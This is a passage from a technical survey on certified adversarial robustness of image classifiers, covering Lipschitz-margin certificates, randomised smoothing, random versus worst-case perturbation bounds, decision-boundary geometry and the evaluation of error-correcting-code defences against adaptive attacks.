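If ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ matters, one might want to choose it well. Suppose all K weight vectors have length 1. Their squared distances, added over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, come to

K² − ‖w₁ + … + w_K‖²,

which is at most K². The average squared distance is therefore at most 2K/(K − 1), and the smallest can't exceed the average. So the smallest distance is at most √(2K/(K − 1)), with equality only if the vectors add up to zero and are all equally far apart. They are then the corners of a regular simplex: a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four. This takes at least K − 1 features.

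Arranging the weights as a simplex gains little over perpendicular weights, which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, unless there are few classes. The distance between simplex weights is 2 for two classes, 1.73 for three, 1.49 for ten and 1.42 for a hundred.

Wider spacing between the weight vectors does not by itself make a classifier more robust, because the logit gap in the certificate's numerator grows along with the distance in its denominator. For example, subtracting the average of ten one-hot weight vectors from each of them, with no offsets, changes no decision and gives a regular simplex of slightly shorter vectors. Scaling these back to length 1 multiplies every logit by the same number, which again changes no decision. The two steps increase the smallest distance from 1.41 to 1.49, but the logit gaps also grow by the same 5%, so every certificate stays the same.

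The simplex does provide target positions for the features. If the features of class i lie at R·wᵢ, the nearest tie is halfway to the nearest R·wⱼ, at a distance of 0.745R for a ten-class simplex and 0.707R for perpendicular weights. The certificate benefits only if the feature map places inputs at these positions without becoming steeper. Doubling all the features doesn't improve the certificate, because it doubles both R and L.

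For any readout, if two inputs a distance d apart get different classes, their robust radii add up to at most d, because the segment between them must cross a class boundary.

### Training with the formulas

An ordinary loss does little to encourage large certificates, so several methods build the certificate formulas into training. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·c·L to every logit except that of the true class, where c is the radius the user wants. The true class's logit must then exceed every other original logit by √2·c·L for the prediction to count as correct. Since L enters the loss, training can reduce the loss by widening the margins or lowering L. Estimating L during training takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

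On a small MNIST network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Part of the gain came from a tighter bound, since the estimated ratio of the computed L to the steepest slope found fell from 39.9 to 1.42. On a 16-layer network that classifies house numbers, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, but accuracy against attacks of size 0.5 rose from 21% to 55%. The median certified radius for this network was about 0.03, far below what one would expect from the attack results.

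Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turn the certificate into an extra class. If j is the top class and Lᵢ the constant of logit i, the added logit is the largest value of

zᵢ + (Lᵢ + Lⱼ)ε

over the rivals i. It is the highest score a rival could reach relative to class j after a perturbation of size ε. If it exceeds zⱼ, the network rejects the input, and otherwise the prediction is certified at radius ε. With one constant L for all logits, the network accepts an input when its margin exceeds 2Lε. A tighter variant replaces Lᵢ + Lⱼ with a constant for the gap itself. Training uses an ordinary loss in which the extra class is never the right answer. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) extends the construction to a readout that returns the top k classes, where each of the k must stay ahead of every class outside.

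Leino and colleagues prove that if local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, some other classifier makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with a single global constant. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier. For their CIFAR-10 network, the proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.8, while a search for steep directions found a lower bound of 11.0. The network classified 77.0% of test images correctly and certified 58.4% at a radius of 36/255. Randomised smoothing certified 64.2%, but with a small chance of error for each image. It took over ten hours for the test set, compared with 0.4 seconds for the Lipschitz certificates.

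Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, loosen the constraint on the readout weights. Earlier networks kept the joint constant at 1 by making the rows of the readout matrix perpendicular unit vectors. Turning one row towards its class therefore forces the others to turn, which is a problem with a hundred classes. Last-layer normalisation keeps the rows at length 1 but lets them point in any direction, and the certificate is computed with the readout-weights formula. In one of their networks on CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy by 4.80 percentage points and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 4.71.

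Singla and colleagues found that rows grew long when their length wasn't fixed, and they attribute the smaller certificates to the larger ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. That can't be the whole explanation, because scaling all rows and offsets by the same factor doesn't change the certificate. A more likely reason is that lengthening the rows is an easy way to lower the loss, since it increases the margins without moving the features farther from the borders.

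### The best certified accuracies, and ReLU's part in them

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The smallest radius in common use, 36/255, allows a change of 36 grey levels in one colour value of one pixel, or about 0.65 of a level in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image at once.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest figures for Lipschitz networks in 2025 and 2026. Its architecture keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and moves information across the image by shifting some channels by one pixel, instead of using convolutions. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, and with networks built from SLL layers, a ReLU design by Araujo and colleagues. An asterisk marks training with additional generated images.

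| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt* | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet* | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL* | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt* | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet* | 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
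| CIFAR-100 | SLL* | 83 million | 59.4% | 47.6% | 27.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not given |
| ImageNet | BRONet* | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a separately trained LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters certified 22.4% of images, against 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. At 36/255, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt at a twentieth of the size. The 3-point advantage that Hu and colleagues claim is over BRONet trained without those images.

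In place of ReLU, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers in each layer and leaves the rest unchanged. The networks of Leino and colleagues and of Singla and colleagues mostly sort pairs of numbers (MinMax or MaxMin), and Leino and colleagues found that this certified more than ReLU did.

ReLU units can compute all of these functions, but the product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. For example, the absolute value |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t) has constant 1. The layer that turns t into (t, −t) has spectral norm √2, and so does the layer that adds the two results, so the product is 2. For a composition of 32 absolute values computed this way, the bound would be too large by a factor of about 4 billion.

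A residual layer, which adds its input to its output, avoids this. It can write the same function as t + 2·max(0, −t), a special case of a ReLU layer that Brau and colleagues list as having constant 1. They also cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that residual ReLU networks of this kind can approximate any one-output function with constant 1 on a bounded, closed set. Whether this also holds for functions with several outputs is an open question. SLL layers have this residual form, which fits their fairly small deficit in the table.

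### When the constant is wrong

Every formula in this section divides by L, so an L that is too small produces false certificates. The power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above. They also report that Tobler and colleagues, while formally verifying a certifier of this type, found exploitable flaws in the reference code of Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. A related concern applies to LipNeXt, which is trained in low-precision arithmetic although its certificates assume exactly orthogonal matrices.

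## Random perturbations compared with worst-case ones

A certificate covers every perturbation up to a given size, including the worst one. Sensor noise isn't chosen to cause a mistake, so we may only need to know how often it changes the class. In high dimensions, an input can lie very close to another class even though almost every random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to that class leaves the input's class unchanged.

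Kůrková studies random perturbations. She defines "local robustness" at an input x as the probability that the network assigns x and x + ξ to the same class, where ξ has length r and a uniformly random direction. All distances here are in the l2 norm.

### How likely a random step is to cross a hyperplane

Suppose a hyperplane lies at distance a from x, with 0 < a ≤ r. The step is ξ = r·u, where u is a random unit vector, and u₁ is the component of u directly toward the hyperplane. The step reaches the hyperplane if u₁ ≥ t, where t = a/r. The unit vectors with u₁ ≥ t form a cap on the unit sphere, so the probability of reaching the hyperplane is the fraction of the sphere's surface that the cap covers.

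To bound this share, join every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere. The segments fill a cone-shaped part of the unit ball, and its share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the surface. If t is at most 1/√2, this part fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²), centred at height t. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so

P(crossing) ≤ (1 − t²)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−t²d/2) = exp(−a²d/(2r²)).

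The second step uses 1 − s ≤ exp(−s). If t is above 1/√2, the part fits inside a ball of radius 1/(2t), which gives the same final bound.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 pixel values. For a = 0.1 and r = 1, the bound is exp(−15.36), or about 2 in 10 million. Since u₁ is approximately normal, with standard deviation 1/√d, the true probability is about 14 times smaller than the bound. A random step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.018 towards or away from any given hyperplane.

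The bound improves with the dimension d only if the total length r of the noise stays fixed, so that each pixel changes less as the number of pixels grows. If the standard deviation σ in every pixel stays fixed instead, the length is about r = σ√d, the exponent becomes −a²/(2σ²), and the bound no longer depends on d.

### The bound for a whole network

Kůrková's Theorem 4.2 extends the cap bound to a ReLU network with one thresholded output. Her Theorem 4.1 divides the input space into convex pieces with at most n faces each, where n is the number of units, including the output unit. A step can leave its piece only by crossing one of the hyperplanes that contain the faces. Adding up the cap bounds gives

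P(same class) ≥ 1 − n·exp(−a²d/(2r²)),

where a is now the distance from x to the nearest face. The theorem covers every input that doesn't lie exactly on a face.

The same proof works for argmax over K logits, where a piece has at most N + K − 1 faces for N hidden units. We only need to replace n with this number. For d = 3,072, r = 1 and 10,000 faces, the bounds on the probability of a change of class are:

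| Distance a to the nearest face | Bound for one face | Bound for 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 0.00005 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | 215 |

An upper bound on a probability is useful only if it is below 1, which here requires a to exceed r√(2 ln n/d), or 0.077 in this example. With a million faces the threshold is still only 0.095, so the number of units matters little for a given a. By Kůrková's formula, the benefit of high dimension is lost only within a distance of order 1/√d from the faces, which is much larger than the order 1/d she states.

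She also writes that her arguments don't extend to convolutional networks, but the bound does extend to them, because convolutions are also affine maps. Each position of each filter counts as a separate unit, so n is large.

The bound can be much stronger when the class regions are convex. If all ten regions of a ten-class network are convex, each has at most nine faces, and every face separates two classes. We can then replace 10,000 with 9 and a with the robust radius. At a radius of 0.05, the bound is 0.19 instead of 215. Almost all of the 10,000 faces in the general bound come from hidden units, and the class may be the same on both sides of such a face.

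### How near the activation faces are

The distance a in the theorem can be far smaller than the robust radius. At (−0.01, 0.5) in the example network, the nearest face is 0.01 away, but the nearest point of another class is 0.36 away. Such inputs are typical in a large network. Each of the N hidden units switches on or off at some distance from the input. If these distances behave like independent random numbers that can be arbitrarily close to zero, the smallest is of order 1/N.

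Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that in networks with random weights and one output, the average distance from a random point to the nearest face is at least a constant divided by the number of units, N. This lower bound doesn't prove that the distance shrinks as the network grows, but their measurements show that it does. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. They used 10,000 random points and found similar results with training and test images. In one network they examined more closely, individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude.

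For 192 hidden units, 1.5/*N* is 0.008, so the theorem's bound is below 1 only for random steps shorter than about 0.07. In an MNIST image, that is about 0.0024 per pixel, less than one grey level if pixels range from 0 to 1. If the same relation held for a CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 units, *a* would be at most 0.00015 and the bound would be useless for every *r* above 0.002. The 0.002 in the table came from *a* = 0.1, which is over 600 times that limit. So the number of units has a mild effect only if we hold *a* fixed, and in practice *a* falls as units are added.

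Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, calculate how many faces to expect in networks with Gaussian weights. They keep the depth fixed and widen the layers in proportion to one another. With a single input, the expected number of kinks in the output grows in proportion to the number of units. Under a standard scaling of the weights, with offsets of standard deviation 1, each unit in layer ℓ adds about 0.45/√ℓ kinks per unit of length near zero, so a first layer of 1,000 units adds about 450. With more inputs, the total area of the faces in a bounded set also grows in proportion to the number of units. These formulas hold the number of inputs fixed while the network grows, so we can't use them to work out what happens to a when both increase.

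Training may move the faces away from the data. In networks trained on a breast cancer dataset, Özkan and Hirsch found that segments between two inputs of the same class crossed fewer faces after training, while segments between inputs of different classes crossed more. If this held for image classifiers, a typical image could be farther from a face than it would be with random weights. But Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST measurements include trained networks, in which the distance stayed within a small factor of its initial value.

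A random step in a large network may therefore cross many faces without changing the class. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee, even though the network is robust to the noise. Hanin and Rolnick suggest using the distance to the nearest face as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial input, because two inputs in the same activation region probably get the same class. This is only a heuristic, since a class border can run through an activation region.

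### Rare, dense or nearby

Even where the theorem's bound is strong, it does not apply to a perturbation chosen by an attacker. If the face at distance 0.1 is a class border, an attacker can reach it with a step of length 0.1, while a random step of length 1 almost never reaches it. The low probability means only that adversarial directions are a small share of all directions.

Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", and therefore lie near virtually every test image. Kůrková concludes that her theorem supports the claim about low probability but refutes the claim about density, because an input at a positive distance from every face has a ball around it in which the class doesn't change.

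The support for the first part holds only if a is large enough, and the MNIST measurements cast doubt on that. It also concerns uniformly random perturbations, whereas Szegedy and colleagues wrote about the images in a test set.

The refutation is correct if "dense" has its mathematical meaning, that adversarial inputs lie arbitrarily close to every input. But it doesn't require a theorem about ReLU networks, because in any classifier with continuous logits, an input with a positive margin keeps its class in some small ball around it. The part of the conjecture that matters for security is that adversarial inputs lie near almost every test image, which can be true even if they aren't dense. For example, the inputs whose first coordinate is within 0.0001 of a multiple of 0.2 fill only 0.1% of the space, yet no input is more than 0.1 away from one of them. Kůrková's theorem doesn't rule out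 adversarial inputs arranged like this.

### The gap between random and nearest distances

If x lies in a half-space at distance a from the bounding hyperplane, and v is a random unit vector in d dimensions, then the line through x along v meets the hyperplane at distance a/|v₁| from x, where v₁ is the component of v perpendicular to the hyperplane. The size of this component is typically about 1/√d, so the distance along v is typically about a√d, with a median of 1.48·a√d. For a = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the median is 8.2, or 82 times the distance to the nearest point on the hyperplane.

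Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already distinguished robustness to random perturbations from robustness to worst-case ones. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, add an intermediate case, in which they pick a random m-dimensional subspace and look for the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the class. A unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane has a projection of length about √(m/d) onto the subspace, so the perturbation must have length about a√(d/m). Setting m = 1 gives the random case, and m = d gives the worst case. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one in the full space.

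Their first theorem gives a range for the distance for affine classifiers with K classes. The range depends on m and on a chosen number δ, and it contains the distance with probability at least 1 − 2(K + 1)δ. For the same probability, more classes require a smaller δ, which widens the range slightly. For ten classes and m = 250, the distance lies between 0.86 and 1.19 times a√(d/m) with probability at least 90%. The range is much wider for a single random direction, because that direction can be almost parallel to the border.

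A second theorem covers classifiers with smooth, nearly flat borders. To measure curvature at a border point, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball on each side that touches the border there without crossing it, and keep the smaller radius. The border's curvature is one divided by the smallest such radius anywhere along it. At a crease, no ball can fit inside the narrower side and touch the crease, so the radius is zero and the curvature is infinite. The border between two classes in a ReLU network usually has creases where it crosses activation faces, so the theorem usually doesn't apply.

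The predicted distances were still accurate in practice. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers, including VGG-19, a large convolutional network with ReLU units. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the average distance over 1,000 images per network was between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction. They used an attack to measure both the distance in the subspace and the shortest distance, so both are upper bounds on the true distances. In another test, they searched a subspace spanned by shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding a pattern of these words, too faint to see, made the network classify an image as a pineapple.

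*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the comparison to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise, rounding errors and correlated Gaussian noise.

### Adversarial inputs in networks with random weights

The √d gap relates the distance to the class boundary in a random direction to the shortest distance, but it doesn't determine how small the shortest distance is. Several theorems show that this distance is small in ReLU networks with random weights and a single output whose sign decides the class.

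A rough calculation shows why worst-case perturbations can be small compared with the image. In a ReLU network without offsets, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output f by the same factor, so f(x) = ∇f(x) · x. If the gradient points in a direction unrelated to x, the product is typically about ‖∇f(x)‖·‖x‖/√d in size, where d is the number of input dimensions. If f were affine, the distance to the border would be |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. For an image, this is the root-mean-square pixel value, which is at most 1 if pixels lie between 0 and 1. So the length of the required perturbation doesn't grow with the resolution, while the length of the image grows with √d.

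A proof is difficult because f isn't affine, since its gradient jumps at every activation face. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows that f is close to linear in a fairly large ball around x, with an error that shrinks as the layers get wider. A step may cross many faces, but together they change the gradient very little. The sum behind Kůrková's theorem, by contrast, counts every crossing as a possible change of class.

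The theorems differ in the architectures they cover. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) covers networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before it. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement for two-layer networks. Bartlett and colleagues allow any constant depth, as long as the layer widths are polynomially related. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses the same question for convolutional networks.

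The theorems for one output also apply to argmax if the readout weights of the K classes are independent Gaussian vectors. The difference between two of these vectors is also Gaussian, so the logit difference zᵢ − zⱼ is itself a random network with one output. If class i has the largest logit, a small perturbation that reverses the sign of this difference changes the predicted class. We don't know in advance which class will have the largest logit, so we need the theorem to hold for all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that it fails for at least one pair is at most the sum of the small failure probabilities for each pair.

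This shows that adversarial inputs can exist even in untrained networks and without any peculiarity in the data. It doesn't prove that trained networks have nearby adversarial inputs, because training changes the weights in ways that depend on the data.

### Changing only a few coordinates

According to Bartlett and colleagues, Daniely and Shacham built on *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* by Shamir and colleagues (2019). The Hamming distance is the number of input coordinates changed, regardless of the size of each change. Shamir and colleagues argue that in a network with K classes, an attacker should be able to reach any chosen class by changing roughly K coordinates.

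The argument is simplest for an affine classifier, whose decision depends only on K − 1 differences between logits. We can usually give these differences any values we like by changing K − 1 coordinates and leaving the others fixed, because this means solving K − 1 linear equations in K − 1 unknowns. For the ten digits, nine pixels are enough. Geometrically, K − 1 hyperplanes in general position have a common point, and every combination of sides occurs around it. Changing the chosen coordinates lets us reach such a point from any input. The number of coordinates needed grows with K but not with the size of the image.

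This relies on several assumptions:

- The equations must have a solution. They may not if the chosen pixels have no influence on the logits, or if two logits depend on them in the same way. An unreachable class also stays out of reach.
- In a ReLU network the equations change at every activation face, so the attacker has to proceed in small steps and solve them again in each region. At (−5, −5) in the example network, small changes have no effect at all.
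- Each coordinate must be free to take any value. Real pixels have limits, and an attacker who runs into them needs to change more pixels.

We can estimate how large the changes must be by treating the chosen pixels as a subspace. If all pixels have a similar influence on a logit difference, a perturbation that changes only k of them must have length a√(d/k) to tie with one rival. For nine of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and a = 0.1, this length is 1.85, or about 0.6 for each number changed. Such changes would be easy to see but would often stay within the allowed pixel range. Reaching a chosen class while also controlling all the other logits can take larger changes.

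### From random noise to a certificate

Randomised smoothing turns robustness to random noise into a guarantee against the worst case. It replaces the network's decision at x with the class the network outputs most often when we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

Let p₁ be the probability that the network picks class i at x plus noise. We know only this probability, not the shape of class i's region. We want to know how far p₁ can fall if an attacker moves x by δ.

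Moving x shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by δ. At a point y, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original one is

exp((y − x) · δ/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far y lies in the direction of δ. In the worst case, i's region consists of the points with the smallest ratio. These points form a half-space facing away from δ, (y − x) · δ ≤ c, with c chosen so that its original probability is p₁. Any other region with original probability p₁ replaces some of these points with points outside the half-space, where the ratio is higher, so it keeps at least as much probability after the shift.

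For a half-space, only the noise along δ matters, and we can compute the new probability as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, class i keeps its majority as long as this is above 1/2, so the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁).

With more classes, a rival can win without a majority. By the same argument, a rival with probability p₂ can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two bounds meet at

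‖δ‖ = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

which is the certified radius if p₂ is the probability of the strongest rival. These are the radii that Brau and colleagues obtain from Lipschitz constants. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2, the many-class radius is 0.27. Without knowing p₂, we could only assume that it is at most 1 − p₁, and the radius would be 0.13.

The √d gap also appears in these certificates. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step of length 1 is nearly the same as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.018. For a = 0.1 and 10,000 faces, Kůrková's bound guarantees that at most 0.2% of such steps change the class, which gives the smoothed classifier a certified radius of 0.018 × 2.9, or about 0.05. So even though almost all random steps of length 1 leave the class unchanged, the certificate covers worst-case perturbations only up to about a twentieth of that length. If the region is a half-space at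 distance 0.1 and we know the exact probability, the formula gives the true distance, 0.1.

### Borders around trained networks' inputs

*Robustness of classifiers* measures distances in random subspaces. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* looks for the directions in which the border is closest. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, it searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on until it has 50 directions. It tests two residual architectures, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

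The study's accuracy figures imply the following shares of images for which the border lies within a given distance:

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |

For the network with ordinary training, the tenth direction is almost as dangerous as the first. The border also stays close between these directions. The study sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and found that the average distance to the border grew slowly and smoothly as dimensions were added. This average may make the border look closer than it is, because it leaves out directions in which the border lay beyond the valid pixel range. For ordinary training, these were up to 60% of the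 samples.

The search found 50 directions for every image, which suggests that the borders bend around the images. With a ten-class affine classifier, it would find at most nine, assuming an exact search and no pixel limits. Each class region of such a classifier has at most nine faces, and a direction perpendicular to the normals of all these faces never reaches a border. On MNIST, however, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

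A network can be robust to random noise even when a class border is close to an image in 50 directions. In a 3,072-dimensional space, only about 13% of the length of a random step lies in a given 50-dimensional subspace, so a random step would need a length of about 2 to move 0.25 within that subspace. Adversarial inputs can therefore fill a large connected area near an image, yet random noise is very unlikely to produce one. The study presents its results as evidence against the idea that adversarial inputs are isolated points.

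It also reports that adversarial training makes borders flatter. At border points near 50 of the images, the training reduced curvature more in the directions found by the search than in random ones. In all networks, the border curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

These curvature results come from networks without ReLU units. The formula for curvature needs second derivatives, so the study used ELU, a smooth function that equals t for positive t and levels off at −1 for very negative t. (Its second derivative still jumps at t = 0.) The border of a ReLU network is flat inside each activation region and bends only at the creases between regions, so the formula would give zero almost everywhere, however strongly the border bends overall. In the example network, the border between A and B turns by 45 degrees at (0, 1) and has no curvature on either side. To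 test whether adversarial training flattens the borders of ReLU networks, one would have to add up the angles at all the creases over a given distance along the border.

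## Changing the readout as a defence

Several defences replace argmax with codewords, with prototypes or with a rule that can reject an input. Most of them also retrain the hidden layers, usually with a different loss, and many split one network into several. A gain in robustness may therefore come from the training or the extra networks instead of the readout. The gain may also not be real, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high.

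### The case for codewords

Verma and Swami give three reasons why a code should help. First, their decoder leaves more of the output space uncertain. Second, their 16-bit Hadamard codewords differ in eight positions, whereas one-hot codewords differ in two. Third, separate networks compute different groups of bits, which makes the bits less likely to fail together.

All this concerns output space, but an attacker changes the input. Verma and Swami connect the two using J, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ changes the logits by about Jδ, whose length is at most ‖J‖·‖δ‖. They observe similar values of ‖J‖ for different readouts and conclude that classes farther apart in output space are also farther apart in input space.

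How much a code increases the distance to a tie depends heavily on how its bits respond to the input. Suppose two codewords differ in m positions, and the decoder compares their inner products with the raw logits. Suppose also that each of the m logits has the right sign, size s and a gradient of length g. The two classes tie when the sum of these sizes, with wrong-signed logits counted as negative, falls from ms to zero. If every logit falls fastest in the same direction, the sum falls at a rate of up to mg, so the tie is s/g away, the same as for a single bit. If the m gradients are perpendicular, the rate is at most √m·g and the distance is √m·s/g, which is 2.8 times the single-bit distance when m = 8.

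The first tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a misclassified input by repeatedly following a gradient. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, or about 8 grey levels. Verma and Swami report these accuracies on the attacked images:

| Readout | Networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 8.2% | 7.0% |
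| One-hot code, logistic decoder | 1 | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| 16-bit code, tanh decoder | 1 | 42.1% | 9.9% |
| One-hot code, logistic decoder | 2 | 38.2% | 10.0% |
| 16-bit code, tanh decoder | 4 | 92.9% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code, tanh decoder | 4 | 89.8% | 57.4% |
| 64-bit code, tanh decoder | 4 | not tested | 60.1% |
| Softmax with adversarial training | 1 | 92.5% | 47.0% |

The code ensembles also classified unperturbed CIFAR-10 images slightly better than the softmax network did. Using a code in one network gained only 3 points over softmax on CIFAR-10, as did splitting a one-hot readout between two networks. Nearly all the improvement appeared when Verma and Swami combined a code with an ensemble. But the code ensembles had four networks and the one-hot ensemble had only two, so even if the table's numbers are accurate, they don't isolate the effect of the code.

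### Why the first figures were too high

A readout can hide a nearby border from a gradient-based test. The example network classifies the input (3, 0.5) as C, and the border with B is 1.06 away. If the test uses tanh(10(zC − zB)) instead of zC − zB, the sign is the same everywhere, so the border doesn't move. But zC − zB is 1.5 at this input, so tanh is evaluated at 15, where it is almost flat, and the length of the gradient drops from 1.41 to about 5 × 10⁻¹². In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(15) rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero. The test then has no direction to follow and counts the input as robust.

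Researchers call this gradient masking. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found it in Verma and Swami's code (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The code applied a logistic function to the logits, then a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which is numerically very unstable.

The original results already showed that the test had missed errors. On MNIST, the network still classified nearly 40% of images correctly when each pixel could change by 0.5. But a perturbation of that size can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so it can be right for only about one image in ten. Verma and Swami drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, taking the sharp fall in accuracy around 0.5 as evidence against gradient masking.

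Tramèr and colleagues designed an adaptive test, one tailored to the defence, that avoided the unstable operations. At 0.031 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%, and a more thorough search brought it below 5%. They circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all of the defences' designers had already run some kind of adaptive test. They claim only that the published tests couldn't support the underlying ideas, not that the ideas are worthless.

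### Further tests of code networks

An attacker who needs a particular wrong class has a harder task than one who accepts any error. Zhang and colleagues tested this case on 300 images per dataset. They built their own version of the defence, in which 16 or 32 branches shared their first six layers and each computed one bit. For comparison, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary one-hot network. The table gives the highest success rates, with the average distortion converted to root-mean-square grey levels per pixel value (out of 255).

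| Dataset | Code: success | Code: change | One-hot: success | One-hot: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 3.1 | 100% | 2.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.3% | 2.9 | 81.5% | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 72.3% | 19.5 | 78.0% | 13.9 |

Attacks on the code networks needed perturbations 20–50% larger, so these networks may have been slightly more robust. Zhang and colleagues call the gain minor. It could also come from the separate branches or from the use of a different attack, one designed for the code networks. A later attack by Tondi and colleagues reached the chosen class for 99% of the traffic signs and for every CIFAR-10 and MNIST image. The lower success rate on MNIST in the table was therefore partly due to the earlier attack's limitations.

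Black-box tests, which don't use the defended network's gradients, are another check on gradient masking. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, ran such tests on nine defences, including codewords, with CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Seven of the nine improved accuracy on attacked images by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The study left out adversarial training because it can strengthen almost any defence and would obscure where a gain came from.

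### One network per bit

Philippon and Gagné trained a complete network for each bit, whereas earlier designs shared layers to save computation. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) instead trained all the bits jointly and chose the code to make the bits' tasks as different as possible.

Philippon and Gagné tested 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with several attacks, including adaptive ones. The table shows accuracy under the most successful attack in each norm, with perturbations of up to 0.031 in l-infinity or 1.0 in l2.

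| Model | Unperturbed | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks, probabilities added | 90.9% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 16 bits, groups of four share features | 88.5% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 16 bits, pairs share features | 87.5% | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 16 bits, separate networks | 85.8% | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| 32 bits, separate networks | 86.6% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| 64 bits, separate networks | 87.5% | 23.6% | 16.3% |

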